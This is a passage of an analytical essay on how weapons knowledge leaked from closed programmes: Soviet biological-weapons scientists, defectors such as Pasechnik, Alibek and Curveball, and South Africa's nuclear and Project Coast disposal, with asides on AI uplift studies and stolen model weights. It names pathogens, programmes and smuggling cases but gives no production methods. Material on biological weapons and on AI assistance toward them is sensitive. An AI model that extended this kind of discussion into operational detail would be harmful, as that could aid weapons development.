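Ball concluded that "the programs work". With about 300 people in each group, a gap of 13 points is roughly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but other explanations are harder to exclude. Scientists had to compete for grants, and those who won them may have had better prospects at home anyway. The interviewers also told people that the survey would evaluate Western aid. Anyone who wanted that aid to continue had a reason to give a reassuring answer, and grant holders had the most to lose. Steady pay probably made some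 scientists less willing to go, but its effect may well have been smaller than 13 points.

The survey also missed many of the people who mattered most. The nuclear ministry refused access to its institutes, and the 20 institutes surveyed were all "open" ones that mixed civilian and military work. The polling firm had to replace 230 scientists on its original lists, including 83 who no longer worked at the institute and 130 who were abroad or somewhere distant. The sample would therefore have excluded anyone already working in Tehran. In 2004 Gerber and Ball surveyed 600 more scientists at eleven closed biological institutes, but only by letting the institutes' own employees conduct the interviews. They left those answers out of their 2008 analysis because they could not tell how far to trust them.

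Clearly, many more specialists were willing to leave than actually left. If 21 percent of Schweitzer's 60,000 specialists had been open to such a move, that would be about 12,600 people, while there are dozens of known cases at most. The comparison is rough because the survey left out most of the 60,000, and the question was not specifically about weapons work, so a biologist who said yes may have been thinking of a university post.

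Loyalty to Russia and to their institutes held the rest back, according to Schweitzer. Most of the scientists surveyed said they approved of limits on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. Moral scruples were less reliable, at least among physicists. Gerber and Ball had earlier held four focus groups with ISTC-funded physicists, and one group compared a scientist to a prostitute who does whatever work clients will pay for.

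### Why one emigrant carries only part of a weapon

Even a scientist who did go might not have been much use alone. In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Vogel studied a former production plant in Kazakhstan and found that money, recipes and equipment were not enough to make a militarily useful biological weapon without the tacit knowledge that lay in the staff's accumulated experience.

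Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, found the same thing on a larger scale. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, she describes how Vector began in the 1970s with leading virologists from nearby Novosibirsk. They had never worked on weapons and needed about five years to learn, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. American veterans told her that their own programme, which started without such teachers, had taken about two decades. Expertise with one agent also helped little with another.

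The work was also widely spread. *Restricted Science* gives the example of one engineered strain that took the Soviet programme 20 years and teams at three institutes. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Egert recounts that both superpowers suffered long delays and repeated failures when they transferred work between their own sites or teams. If the Soviet state struggled to do this among its own employees, a foreign government with one emigrant scientist would probably have done worse. Secrecy hampered the Soviet programme and would also hamper a covert programme abroad. Ouagrham-Gormley argues in the book that people who must hide their work cannot share what they know freely.

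She also gives an example of how experts misjudge this. A Russian veteran assured her that terrorists could easily make a biological weapon. When she asked him to go through the process from start to finish, he thought of something else they would need to know at each stage, and by the end he had decided it was not so simple.

This argument is strongest against the fear that a lone expert will sell his services to a group starting from nothing. It is weaker when the buyer is a state that already has laboratories and staff. Iran had its own bomb programme, so Danilenko did not need to supply a whole one, and a specialist can greatly help a team that is stuck on his specialty. North Korea tried to hire dozens of people from one design bureau, which suggests it understood that a lone expert would not be enough.

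The skill also fades with time. Vogel argued in *Bioweapons proliferation* (2006) that governments needed ways to measure how such knowledge erodes when nobody practises it. A Biopreparat scientist who was 40 in 1992 would now be 74. Dismissing junior staff in the 1990s presumably sped up the loss, since technicians held some of the skills too.

### Whether AI can replace the missing colleagues

An emigrant's main handicap may have been the lack of his old team. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that a capable AI model could supply some of what the team knew. George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, summarises her view that AI does not remove the knowledge barrier, because new tools need new expertise to solve the problems they create. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* made a similar case a decade earlier, listing as "myths" several common beliefs about how far synthetic biology would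 make biology accessible to outsiders.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 points both ways. The strongest evidence for the objection is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, an American biosecurity group, and its partners published in April 2025. Its questions cover practical laboratory problems that researchers would usually take to an experienced colleague. Expert virologists scored about 22 percent on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 percent. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections the following month because it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would meaningfully help people with a basic technical background make such weapons.

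However, a randomised trial that tested novices on real laboratory work, rather than on answering questions, found no clear benefit from AI. Researchers ran the trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Half could use the leading AI models of the time and half had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.6.

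Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, drawing on the sociologist Harry Collins, distinguishes two kinds of tacit knowledge, which helps explain both results. The first kind could be put into words, but nobody has written it down, so people normally pass it on in person. The second kind cannot be put into words, and learning it takes long practice alongside someone who has it. The virology test suggests that models have absorbed a good deal of the first kind. The trial suggests that, in mid-2025, this was not enough to make up for a novice's lack of the second.

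Current models are far more capable than those in the trial, so its result is a poor guide to what novices could do now. It is also weak evidence about someone like a former Biopreparat scientist, who has the hands-on skill for one part of the work but lacks colleagues for the others. Such a person could judge a model's advice better than a novice and would need less of it. Nobody appears to have published a test of how much a model helps someone with that background.

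## What defectors carried out of closed weapons programmes

The two most senior people known to have left Biopreparat did not join another country's weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran its institute in Leningrad, went to Britain in October 1989. Ken Alibek, its first deputy chief, went to the United States three years later. Both governments mainly wanted to find out about Biopreparat's weapons work and press Moscow to end it.

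### Motive and exit

Nobody defected from Biopreparat in its first fifteen years, according to Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999). Alibek, who was Pasechnik's superior, remembers Pasechnik telling him that he was 51, would soon have to retire and did not know whether he had accomplished what he wanted. Alibek told him that his last four years before retirement could be his best. He also let Pasechnik visit a French maker of pharmaceutical equipment.

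Pasechnik was in Paris when he received a summons to a meeting near Moscow. On the morning of his flight home, a colleague found him fully dressed in bed, with cigarette butts all over the floor, although he did not smoke. His wife waited at the Moscow airport, but he had gone to the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. British intelligence checked his identity and flew him to England a few hours later, according to *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006).

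Alibek, an army colonel and an ethnic Kazakh, took most of a year to leave. In December 1991 he toured American laboratories with a Soviet delegation and saw no weapons programme. His boss, Yury Kalinin, sent the Kremlin a summary claiming the tour had proved that the Americans had one, and Alibek resigned. He went into business in Moscow, where his telephone began to click and policemen noted when he came and went.

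In June 1992 officials at Kazakhstan's new defence ministry offered to make Alibek a general in charge of a "medical-biological directorate". He took this to mean a weapons programme and refused. He suspected that Kalinin was behind the offer, but if it was genuine, Kazakhstan came close to getting the expertise that the United States got a few months later.

A former KGB colleague told Alibek he had been reassuring people that Alibek would never live abroad without his family and would never get permission to take them. When Alibek went to New York on business that September, the Americans wanted him to stay and promised to bring his family out later. He went back for them, told his two young sons they were going on holiday, and flew out with his wife and three children. He has never revealed who helped.

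### Debriefing

In Frontline's interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, Davis describes the months he and his British colleagues spent debriefing Pasechnik. They already believed that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme, but they had few details and many academics doubted them. Pasechnik told them how large the programme was and that much of it was strategic, meaning that it included weapons for use against whole populations as well as armies. His former colleagues in Moscow took comfort that he had never worked in production, so much of what he could say about it would be hearsay, but he could still reveal what Biopreparat was really for.

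Alibek spent nearly every weekday morning of his first year in America in an office in Virginia, answering questions from officials of more agencies than he could keep track of. They asked which stocks and factories remained and showed little interest in what the weapons could do. He did not feel understood until two months in, when he met Bill Patrick, who had developed biological weapons for the US Army before the United States gave them up. What a defector can pass on therefore depends partly on who asks the questions, and passing it on takes a long time even when the defector is willing.

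### Checking Pasechnik's story

Alibek's memoir dates the first British and American protest to late 1989, but Soviet documents in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that the two ambassadors delivered it on 14 May 1990. On 15 May Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev what Hoffman considers a highly selective letter about the programme. On 17 May the US secretary of state, James Baker, gave the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper on the programme. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true. In August, using notes that officials had drafted in Zaikov's office, he told Baker that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

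The governments also negotiated visits, which let the West test what Pasechnik had said. In January 1991 Davis and a small British and American team spent two weeks at four Biopreparat sites. At Obolensk they found a steel chamber with the lights out. When Davis borrowed a torch, one of the hosts seized his hand and would not let go. The inner door was badly dented, as it might be after explosive tests. The hosts said workmen had dented it with a hammer to make it fit. At Vector, a question about smallpox halted the tour for about an hour while staff made telephone calls.

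The team found no weapon, but the hosts had had plenty of time to clean up, and the buildings and equipment matched a weapons programme much better than the hosts' explanations. Alibek later became a second source for the Americans, though not a fully independent one, since both men had worked for Biopreparat. Zilinskas points out that the defectors and the scientists who later spoke in Russia described only the supposedly civilian part of the programme. The defence ministry ran the larger part, and outsiders still know little about it.

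After Pasechnik defected, Biopreparat removed the secret projects from his institute but, by Alibek's account, went on developing weapons elsewhere for two more years. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin banned the programme and publicly admitted that it had broken the treaty. The defection gave Western governments evidence to use in pressing the Soviet government, which had been lying to them, but they got an admission only after that government had fallen.

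### Why defectors exaggerate

A defector usually needs money, protection and the right to stay, and has little but information to offer in return. Once he has told his hosts everything he knows, he has a reason to claim he remembers more or to exaggerate the threat. Alibek's American contacts arranged for him to earn a living as a consultant on biological defence, and South Korea, a French embassy official and a friend with connections to the Israeli government later approached him. This gave him a reason to alarm people, though it does not show that he misled anyone.

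Some of Alibek's claims have held up better than others. He warned that Russian scientists might be combining smallpox with Ebola. Peter Jahrling, an American army virologist who attended some of the debriefings, called the idea "sheer fantasy", and Alibek concedes that he does not know whether anyone made such a virus. His claim that Soviet forces used a biological weapon in Afghanistan is based on a casual remark by an officer.

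Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, offers an innocent explanation for some of these errors. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the leadership made decisions or how the armed forces planned to use the weapons. It would therefore be sensible to trust Alibek most on what he did himself, though some of those claims are disputed too. His memoir opens with a meeting in 1988 at which he and three colonels worked out how to arm SS-18 intercontinental missiles with anthrax. American intelligence officials did not believe such a weapon existed, and Alibek had not described it in his debriefings. Davis, however, thought the Soviets had managed to put living organisms on intercontinental missiles.

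The worst failure to check a defector's claims involved Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer whom American intelligence called Curveball. He sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told its foreign intelligence service that Iraq made biological weapons in trucks. The Germans passed on about a hundred reports but kept the Americans away from him, and only one American is known to have met him before the Iraq war. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the route he said the trucks used, but analysts supposed Iraq had put it there to deceive them.

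Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, described the trucks to the UN Security Council in February 2003, citing an eyewitness. A presidential commission later found that almost everything American intelligence believed about them came from this one man, and that he had invented it. In 2011 he told the Guardian that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein, so he had a political motive as well as a personal one. By the time UN inspectors visited the site and found nothing to support his story, the governments that wanted to believe him had already begun to treat it as established.

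### Hussein Kamel's testimony

Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, had overseen both the production and the concealment of Iraq's weapons. Woods, Palkki and Stout recount that on the night of 7 August 1995 he and his brother drove to Jordan with their families. He had quarrelled with Saddam's eldest son, Uday, who, according to the Middle East Forum, had been intruding on his control of weapons production. People who knew him said he hoped to rule Iraq one day.

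The UN commission responsible for disarming Iraq, UNSCOM, questioned him in Amman two weeks later. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* records that when asked about biological weapons, he answered that "nothing remained". He said Iraq had destroyed its missiles but kept blueprints, production moulds and two launchers. He said the nuclear work had stopped too, but the blueprints were still there on microfiche. Later readers often missed this distinction between what Iraq had ended and what it had kept. He also dismissed a document the inspectors showed him as a forgery, which they already suspected, and called Khidir Hamza, another defector from the nuclear programme, "a professional liar".

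Kamel needed to be useful to his hosts, but he also said he wanted Iraq to return to normal, and Iraq had a better chance of escaping sanctions if it had no weapons. Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN commission, thought many weapons had survived and that Kamel may have honestly believed otherwise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regime's Priority Was Blueprints, Not Arsenal, Defector Told U.N* (2003). American search teams found no stockpiles after the invasion, which suggests Kamel was closer to the truth.

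His flight led to more disclosures than his answers did, because the Iraqi government did not know how much he would say. The government took the inspectors to a chicken farm it said was his and gave them about a million pages of documents it claimed he had been hiding. The Independent reported that the papers looked surprisingly clean for a chicken farm. According to Frontline's *A defector's revelations*, they described research on biological agents but left out work on putting them into weapons. Even so, the documents showed that Iraq had hidden far more than the inspectors had suspected, and the inspections regained political support when some governments were losing patience with them.

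Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, told the UN in 1995 that Iraq's nuclear work had stopped. Exiled opponents of Saddam showed little interest in following him, and in February 1996 he accepted a promise of forgiveness and went home, where gunmen killed him within days. Six years later, in August 2002, US vice-president Dick Cheney nevertheless cited the testimony of defectors, including Kamel, as evidence that Iraq had resumed its nuclear programme.

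### Iran and North Korea

Shahram Amiri, an Iranian specialist in radioactive isotopes, also went home. He disappeared during a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia in June 2009. A year later he said in one video that American and Saudi agents had kidnapped him, and in another that he was studying freely in the United States. He then walked into the office that handled Iran's affairs in Washington and flew to Tehran, where officials welcomed him as a hero. American officials told reporters that he had been a paid informant for years and had left about $5 million behind. Iran hanged him in 2016 for giving secrets to the enemy. He had left a wife and young son in Iran, which may explain his return better than either government's account.

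Ali Reza Asgari, a former Iranian deputy defence minister, vanished from Istanbul in the winter of 2006–07. A former German defence official later wrote that Asgari had revealed that North Korea was helping with a secret reactor in Syria, which Israel bombed in September 2007. Iran says foreign agents abducted him, and no government has published what he said, if he said anything.

Even less is public about people who left North Korea's own weapons programmes. Its ambassador to Egypt defected to the United States in 1997 and presumably knew about missile sales in the Middle East, but he was a diplomat. In 2015 South Korea's Yonhap news agency reported that a researcher from a biological and chemical weapons centre had fled to Finland with 15 gigabytes of data on human experiments, far more than anyone could remember. The report relied on an activist's account, and no public confirmation followed.

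### Where the knowledge went

In all these cases the knowledge went to a rival government or to UN inspectors, and in several it helped them uncover a banned programme. This should happen often, because a person who fears his own government needs protection from someone strong enough to resist it. A rival government can offer that protection, and it gains from exposing the programme even if it does not want to copy it. The United States, for example, had given up biological weapons two decades before Pasechnik left Russia.

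But such cases are also more likely to become public. A government eventually has reason to reveal a defector if it uses him to accuse another state, but strong reason to hide him if he is helping it build a weapon. Even a government that makes such accusations can keep quiet about its source for years. The Spectator (1993) said it was the first British publication to name Pasechnik, more than three years after he arrived. A weapons scientist who defected in 2025 could easily still be unknown.

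An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose equal numbers of defectors go to governments that want to expose a programme and to governments that want to copy it. If half of the defections in the first group become public but only one in twenty in the second, the public record will show ten helpful defections for every harmful one.

Some people did take secrets to countries where those secrets could do harm. Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist at Britain's atomic research centre, disappeared into the Soviet Union in 1950 and did not appear in public until 1955. Historians still disagree about how much he gave away. A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch contractor rather than a state, but he took designs for uranium centrifuges with him when he returned to Pakistan in 1975, and they helped Pakistan build its bomb. Alibek writes that at least 25 former Soviet specialists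 in biological weapons were living in the United States by the late 1990s. He had only heard that others were in Iraq and North Korea. The evidence about those two countries may be weaker because the specialists there were hiding, or because hardly anyone went.

Defectors probably do tend to choose their government's rivals, but nobody can say how strong that tendency is. The benefit to arms control is even less dependable, because it also requires the receiving government to check the defector's story and report it honestly.

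### A defector with a working copy

Pasechnik and Alibek could take away only what they remembered, but more complete records existed. In 1991 the Soviet army ordered its final weapons recipes put on microfilm, including the twelve volumes on anthrax, and Alibek worried that a scientist short of money might smuggle out a roll. Even with the full recipe, a buyer would have lacked the Soviet teams' tacit knowledge.

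A defector with a copy of an AI model's weights would be carrying the capability itself. The case is hypothetical, but the weights would be easy to carry. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, and a pocket-sized drive can hold several. The defector would not need to understand the model, so a system administrator could bring out as much as the head of the institute. The new owner would need hardware and some competent engineers rather than a year of interviews with the defector.

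Exaggeration would matter much less if a defector took AI weights, because the new owner could run the model to see what it does. Al-Janabi could keep lying because nobody could test the trucks he described. A stranger would also be more willing to buy a copy he could test, and the defector could sell it again to someone else. Saddam and the Iranian courts could silence Kamel and Amiri once they came home, but killing a defector would not remove the copies he had left abroad.

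A defector's destination would matter more with stolen AI weights than it did for Pasechnik. If he took them to the home country of the company that trained them, the company would gain no new capability but could recognise its own model, which would be strong evidence of the theft. If he took them to a third country, that government would gain a working frontier model and have good reason to keep this secret.

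## South Africa's weapons programmes at the end of apartheid

In the early 1990s South Africa's government wanted to get rid of its weapons programmes before it handed over power, unlike a government that loses secrets to a defector. President F. W. de Klerk took office in 1989 as head of a white minority regime. In February 1990 he lifted the ban on the African National Congress (ANC) and released its leader, Nelson Mandela, who won the first democratic election in April 1994.

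De Klerk's government closed South Africa's nuclear weapons programme and its chemical and biological weapons programme. International inspectors were eventually satisfied that neither a bomb nor enough uranium to make one was missing. The chemical and biological programme's papers, which its head had reported destroyed, turned up in a friend's house in 1997.

### Six bombs and their uranium

South Africa had finished six nuclear devices and was working on a seventh when it stopped. *The Rollback of South Africa's Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (Burgess and Purkitt, 2001) dates the decision to both November 1989 and early 1990. Both dates are probably right, because de Klerk decided soon after taking office and gave written instructions in February 1990. Technicians took the devices apart, melted down the uranium parts and returned the metal to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation.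 An outside auditor, Professor Wynand Mouton, supervised the work. By 1993 staff had also shredded the programme's documents and destroyed its diskettes and hard drives.

In July 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, without disclosing that it had recently had some. IAEA inspectors then had to establish whether the country had declared all its highly enriched uranium, working from the enrichment plant's old operating records. Enrichment concentrates uranium-235 but doesn't create any, so the amount fed into the plant must equal the amount in the product plus the amount left in the waste.

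Small errors in measuring the uranium-235 left in a plant's waste can greatly change the estimate of how much enriched uranium it made. For example, suppose a plant used 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.71 percent uranium-235, to make 90 percent enriched metal. If the waste contained 0.45 percent uranium-235, the plant made about 290 kilograms. If it contained 0.40 percent, the plant made nearly 350 kilograms, and the difference is enough for two bombs. The inspectors in South Africa had the same difficulty, and their first calculations did not balance. After more work, they concluded that the South African plant's possible output was consistent with what the country had declared.

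De Klerk revealed the bombs only in March 1993. Inspectors could then also compare the uranium that had gone to the weapons makers with the uranium that had come back. In his preface to Sokolski and Tertrais, Sokolski still lists South Africa's past production among the cases that are hard to account for. The uranium comparison cannot rule out a small theft, just as the records at Luch could not, but it makes the loss of enough uranium for a bomb unlikely.

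### Why de Klerk gave them up

By the end of 1988 Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, and the Soviet threat that had justified South Africa's nuclear bombs was fading. De Klerk saw no future use for the bombs. He also wanted to end the country's isolation, which was hard to do while it stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Foreign pressure probably mattered less to South Africa's disarmament than its tone suggests. In early 1990 the United States, backed by Britain and Israel, warned South Africa that it would regard the country as hostile unless it disarmed. If de Klerk had already decided to disarm in November 1989, the warning could only have hurried him. According to Burgess and Purkitt, the three governments feared that once the ANC was in power, somebody would sell the programme's assets or secrets to their adversaries in the Middle East.

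There is only indirect evidence that de Klerk himself worried about who would inherit the bombs. He gave the written instruction in the month he released Mandela. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which Mandela's government set up to investigate apartheid-era abuses, found that the old government had systematically destroyed records, with the Cabinet's approval, to keep its secrets from a democratic successor. Shredding the bomb designs fits that pattern, but a government worried about proliferation would also have shredded them. It also mattered in practice who inherited the bombs, because the ANC debated between 1990 and 1994 whether to keep the nuclear programme.

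De Klerk was willing to give up the bombs because they no longer had any military purpose. The coming change of government better explains why he dismantled them so quickly and told the public only afterwards.

### The uranium at Pelindaba

South Africa dismantled its bombs but kept the uranium from them at Pelindaba, a nuclear research centre near Pretoria, and used some of it to make medical isotopes. Bunn puts the stock at hundreds of kilograms. The Center for Public Integrity reported in 2015 that about 220 kilograms remained, enough for up to eight bombs by the IAEA's measure, and that South Africa had turned down American requests to give it up.

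In November 2007 two teams of armed men attacked the site. One team got through a 10,000-volt fence, disabled the intrusion detectors and went to the emergency control centre, where they shot a worker after a struggle. They left without meeting the site's security forces. They did not reach the uranium, and officials described the attack as a burglary. Their aim is still not publicly known. The attackers knew how to switch off the detectors, which suggests that someone who worked there helped them. In 1982 an insider had set off explosives at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear power plant before its operators had loaded any fuel.

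South Africa is safer with uranium in a vault than with finished bombs, because a thief who took the uranium would still have to build a weapon. But governments that de Klerk could not choose will have to guard the uranium for as long as it stays there.

### Project Coast and its companies

South Africa's military started its chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, in 1981 and put an army doctor, Wouter Basson, in charge. In *Project Coast*, Gould and Folb (2002) concluded from interviews, documents and court testimony that the programme's products were mainly meant for controlling crowds and assassinating opponents. They found no sign that it produced anything for weapons on a large scale except a tear gas called CR. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Special Investigation into Project Coast* describes a "sales list" of poisoned or infected cigarettes, milk and whisky.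 The senior researcher who compiled the list confirmed in an affidavit that Basson had asked him to supply a group of people with such toxins.

The work went on inside companies that looked private. Delta G Scientific made chemicals, Roodeplaat Research Laboratories handled the biological work, and Protechnik made protective equipment. This disguise helped the military get round sanctions and buy supplies abroad, and it hid the programme from the rest of the government. A committee of senior officers approved the budget, usually at one meeting a year, and Basson was the main link between the scientists, the army and the politicians.

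De Klerk had known about the nuclear bombs since he was a minister in the early 1980s, but he knew much less about Coast. In March 1990 the military's surgeon general, Niel Knobel, described it to him as a defensive programme. De Klerk ordered it to stop working on lethal chemicals but let it continue with irritants and incapacitating drugs. He did not learn how far Coast's offensive work had gone until around the beginning of 1993, from an investigation by General Pierre Steyn.

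By then the companies had new owners. The defence minister, Magnus Malan, decided in April 1990 to privatise them, and in August 1991 managers and scientists took over Delta G and Roodeplaat. On the day Roodeplaat changed hands, the military cancelled its five-year research contract with the company and so owed the new owners 32.6 million rand, about $11 million. Burgess and Purkitt calculate that over three years insiders acquired more than 50 million rand in state assets for as little as 350,000 rand. Philip Mijburgh, Delta G's managing director and Malan's nephew, was among those who gained most.

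Malan and his colleagues expected the ANC to take power eventually and wanted to keep the arms industry out of its hands. But the sale put staff, laboratories and files under private owners before anyone independent had checked what was in them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Chemical Chronology* (2005) reports that when Roodeplaat closed in the mid-1990s, many of its records and stocks were destroyed or "otherwise disposed of".

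The destruction of the programme's stocks is also poorly documented. Knobel testified that on 27 January 1993 an aircraft dropped drums of drugs and chemicals into the Atlantic under Basson's supervision, and that the police received only small samples to certify. General Georg Meiring, then head of the army, said the dumping took place at the end of that year. The commission found documents that cast doubt on whether the drugs were dumped into the sea on the day Knobel named.

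### Thirteen discs and several trunks

On 7 January 1993 Knobel, Basson and Colonel Ben Steyn, who soon replaced Basson, agreed with the defence minister to scan all of Coast's technical and scientific papers onto optical discs and destroy the originals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative bases this account on Basson's later indictment and Knobel's testimony to the commission. The South African History Archive's catalogue entry *Documents submitted by Knobel (1)* confirms that the minister received a presentation on the programme that day. The archive also lists a 1991 letter about an earlier request to destroy the project's financial documents.

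Mijburgh's company, Data Image Information Systems, did the scanning. A year later Basson told Knobel that the work was finished and the paper gone. The resulting 13 CD-ROMs held formulas and accounts of experiments. No full inventory of them appears to be public.

The discs went into a government safe that needed several keys or combinations. De Klerk and Knobel each had one. Burgess and Purkitt name the head of the intelligence service as the third holder, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology names Colonel Steyn. The safe protected the finished discs, but during the year in which the papers passed through a private company run by a man who had made a fortune from the programme, anyone there could have made a second set.

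On 29 January 1997 police arrested Basson in a Pretoria park as he tried to sell about 1,000 doses of ecstasy. They then searched the home of his friend Samuel Bosch, a banker, and found locked trunks full of Coast documents. Bosch later testified that Mijburgh had brought the trunks from Basson's house in April 1995. He said he had no keys and did not know what was inside.

Sources disagree on the number of trunks. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which had access to them, counted four. Burgess and Purkitt mention five or six trunks and some suitcases, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives six. In May 1997 a lawyer handed over two more trunks, which contained 205 reports on 177 biological research projects. Knobel had evidently relied on Basson's word that the paper was gone.

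The commission's senior researcher, Charles Villa-Vicencio, described the papers as a mixture of keepsakes, recipes already in print, and sensitive technical material. Sources disagree about how much harm the papers could have done. American officials ranked Coast second in sophistication to the Soviet programme, largely because of the range of pathogens it had collected. The commission judged the research "pedestrian" and unproductive. Its scientific adviser was Peter Folb, a pharmacologist who later became Gould's co-author. Both views can be true, since a laboratory can own many dangerous cultures and do poor science with them. Together they suggest that the cultures were worth more to a buyer than most of the reports.

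The investigation led to further copies. At the commission's hearings in June 1998, Knobel and his lawyer handed journalists several documents marked top secret, then had to ask for them back. Months later, officials at the airport detained a Swiss journalist who was leaving the country with documents from those hearings. The state also mislaid part of the commission's record. Bell (2002), in *Burying the truth… again*, reported that 34 boxes, 13 of them from the Coast hearings, had vanished after the justice minister took charge of them. The justice ministry had said they went to the intelligence agency, which denied having them. The archive's catalogue now lists the contents of 34 "sensitive" boxes, so someone evidently found at least some of them.

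### Basson in Libya

Basson had spent years buying equipment, drugs and information abroad for Coast, and he kept his contacts when de Klerk retired him in March 1993. Transnet, a state transport company, hired him at once. In October he made the first of five trips to Libya, officially on Transnet's behalf.

Nothing published proves that he sold Coast's secrets there. According to one account cited by Burgess and Purkitt, Libya originally invited him to help with its chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Meiring said he had shared only defensive techniques and had always acted under instructions. If Meiring was right, the military had authorised the contact and it wasn't leakage. But Mandela said publicly in March 1995 that experts from the programme were visiting Libya without his government's knowledge or consent.

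American and British officials had learned about Basson's activities from South African fraud investigators in August 1993. In November they objected that South Africa's declaration under the Biological Weapons Convention left out too much. On 11 April 1994, sixteen days before the election, their ambassadors delivered a formal protest to de Klerk. They wanted him to brief their experts, investigate the programme's abuses, tell Mandela about it, and destroy its remaining weapons and all its records, including the discs. De Klerk's government replied that the records were a "national asset" and kept them.

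Knobel and Basson later told the commission that the two governments had wanted to keep the programme from the ANC. The commission found the governments' motives unclear. Their demand to destroy the discs before the election fits that explanation, but it is hard to reconcile with their demand to inform Mandela. Both governments also had reason to be discreet because foreign scientists, including Americans, had helped the programme.

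The new government could not legally stop Basson from travelling. At American and British urging, the army rehired him as a surgeon in May 1995. Mandela's cabinet secretary later said the aim was to control his movements and keep his specialist knowledge. The job did not stop Basson from going to Libya again that October. In January 1997, a week before his arrest, he reportedly visited the Libyan embassy in Namibia with Mijburgh and Bosch.

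In 2002 a judge acquitted Basson of all the remaining charges, which included murder, fraud and drug offences. CBW Events' *South Africa Apartheid-era allegations of preparations for CBW*, a bibliography, lists a June 2025 newspaper report that he had gone to court to halt the medical regulator's disciplinary proceedings against him.

### Daan Goosen's offer

Daan Goosen, a veterinarian, was the first managing director of Roodeplaat. He lost the job in the 1980s after complaining, by his own account, that the programme was out of control. Goosen thought Basson had kept the documents because Basson could not reproduce the science himself and needed to have something valuable.

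The Washington Post reported in 2003 that Goosen had offered the FBI a collection of bacteria from the programme and his own expertise the year before. In return he wanted $5 million and permission for up to 19 associates and relatives to settle in the United States. To show he was serious, he supplied a genetically altered bacterium, which a retired American intelligence officer carried to the United States in a toothpaste tube. The FBI declined the deal and told the South African authorities.

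Goosen said that scientists had kept working cultures after the programme closed. The newspaper relied heavily on him and his go-betweens, who all had reason to make the collection sound valuable. But the sample was real, and someone had carried it across a border in their luggage nine years after de Klerk ordered such material destroyed. Like most of the defectors in the public record, Goosen approached a government that wanted the material off the market. But he did so after the programme had closed, and nobody in authority seems to have known what he still had to sell.

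### Why the devices were easier to secure

The two programmes differed partly because of how de Klerk's government managed them. Mouton, an outsider, oversaw the nuclear work. In Coast, Basson supervised the dumping of chemicals and reported on the destruction of the papers, while Mijburgh's company copied them. Both men could profit from keeping something back. De Klerk could have appointed an independent auditor for Coast if he had understood the programme earlier.

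An auditor would have been only a limited help with Coast. Mouton could watch six nuclear devices being reduced to lumps of metal, and the IAEA could later check the weight of that metal against the plant's records without having to trust the staff. Nobody could do a similar calculation for Coast. A witness who sees a document burn or a flask go into the sterilizer still can't tell whether there is a photocopy at home or a vial in another freezer. Anyone trying to confirm that a state had deleted stolen AI weights would face the same problem.

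Dismantling the devices before the election also meant that the new government had no bombs to inherit, lose or fight over. But the scientists still had their knowledge after their programme closed, and they had fewer reasons to be loyal. Privatisation made a few of them rich and left others without work. All of them could expect to be investigated by a government they had been hired to fight, so they may have seen keeping some papers or cultures as insurance.

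The nuclear programme also leaked through people who had worked for it. In 2004, at a factory near Johannesburg, South African police found eleven shipping containers of equipment for a uranium enrichment plant. It was bound for Libya through A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. One of the men responsible, Gerhard Wisser, ran an engineering company that had supplied South Africa's own enrichment programme under apartheid. He pleaded guilty in 2007.

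## What happened to weapons stocks in Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran

F. W. de Klerk had more than four years to get rid of South Africa's nuclear weapons before he left office. Saddam Hussein lost Baghdad three weeks after the American-led invasion of Iraq began in March 2003. Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya broke up during a civil war in 2011, and Bashar al-Assad fled Syria in December 2024 after an offensive that lasted less than two weeks. None of these three leaders arranged for anyone to take over the weapons sites. Villagers, militias and scrap dealers got into several of the sites, and often ignored what foreign governments had worried about most.

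Iran's government has survived two rounds of bombing, but nobody outside the country can now check what happened to its enriched uranium.

### Barrels and explosives in Iraq

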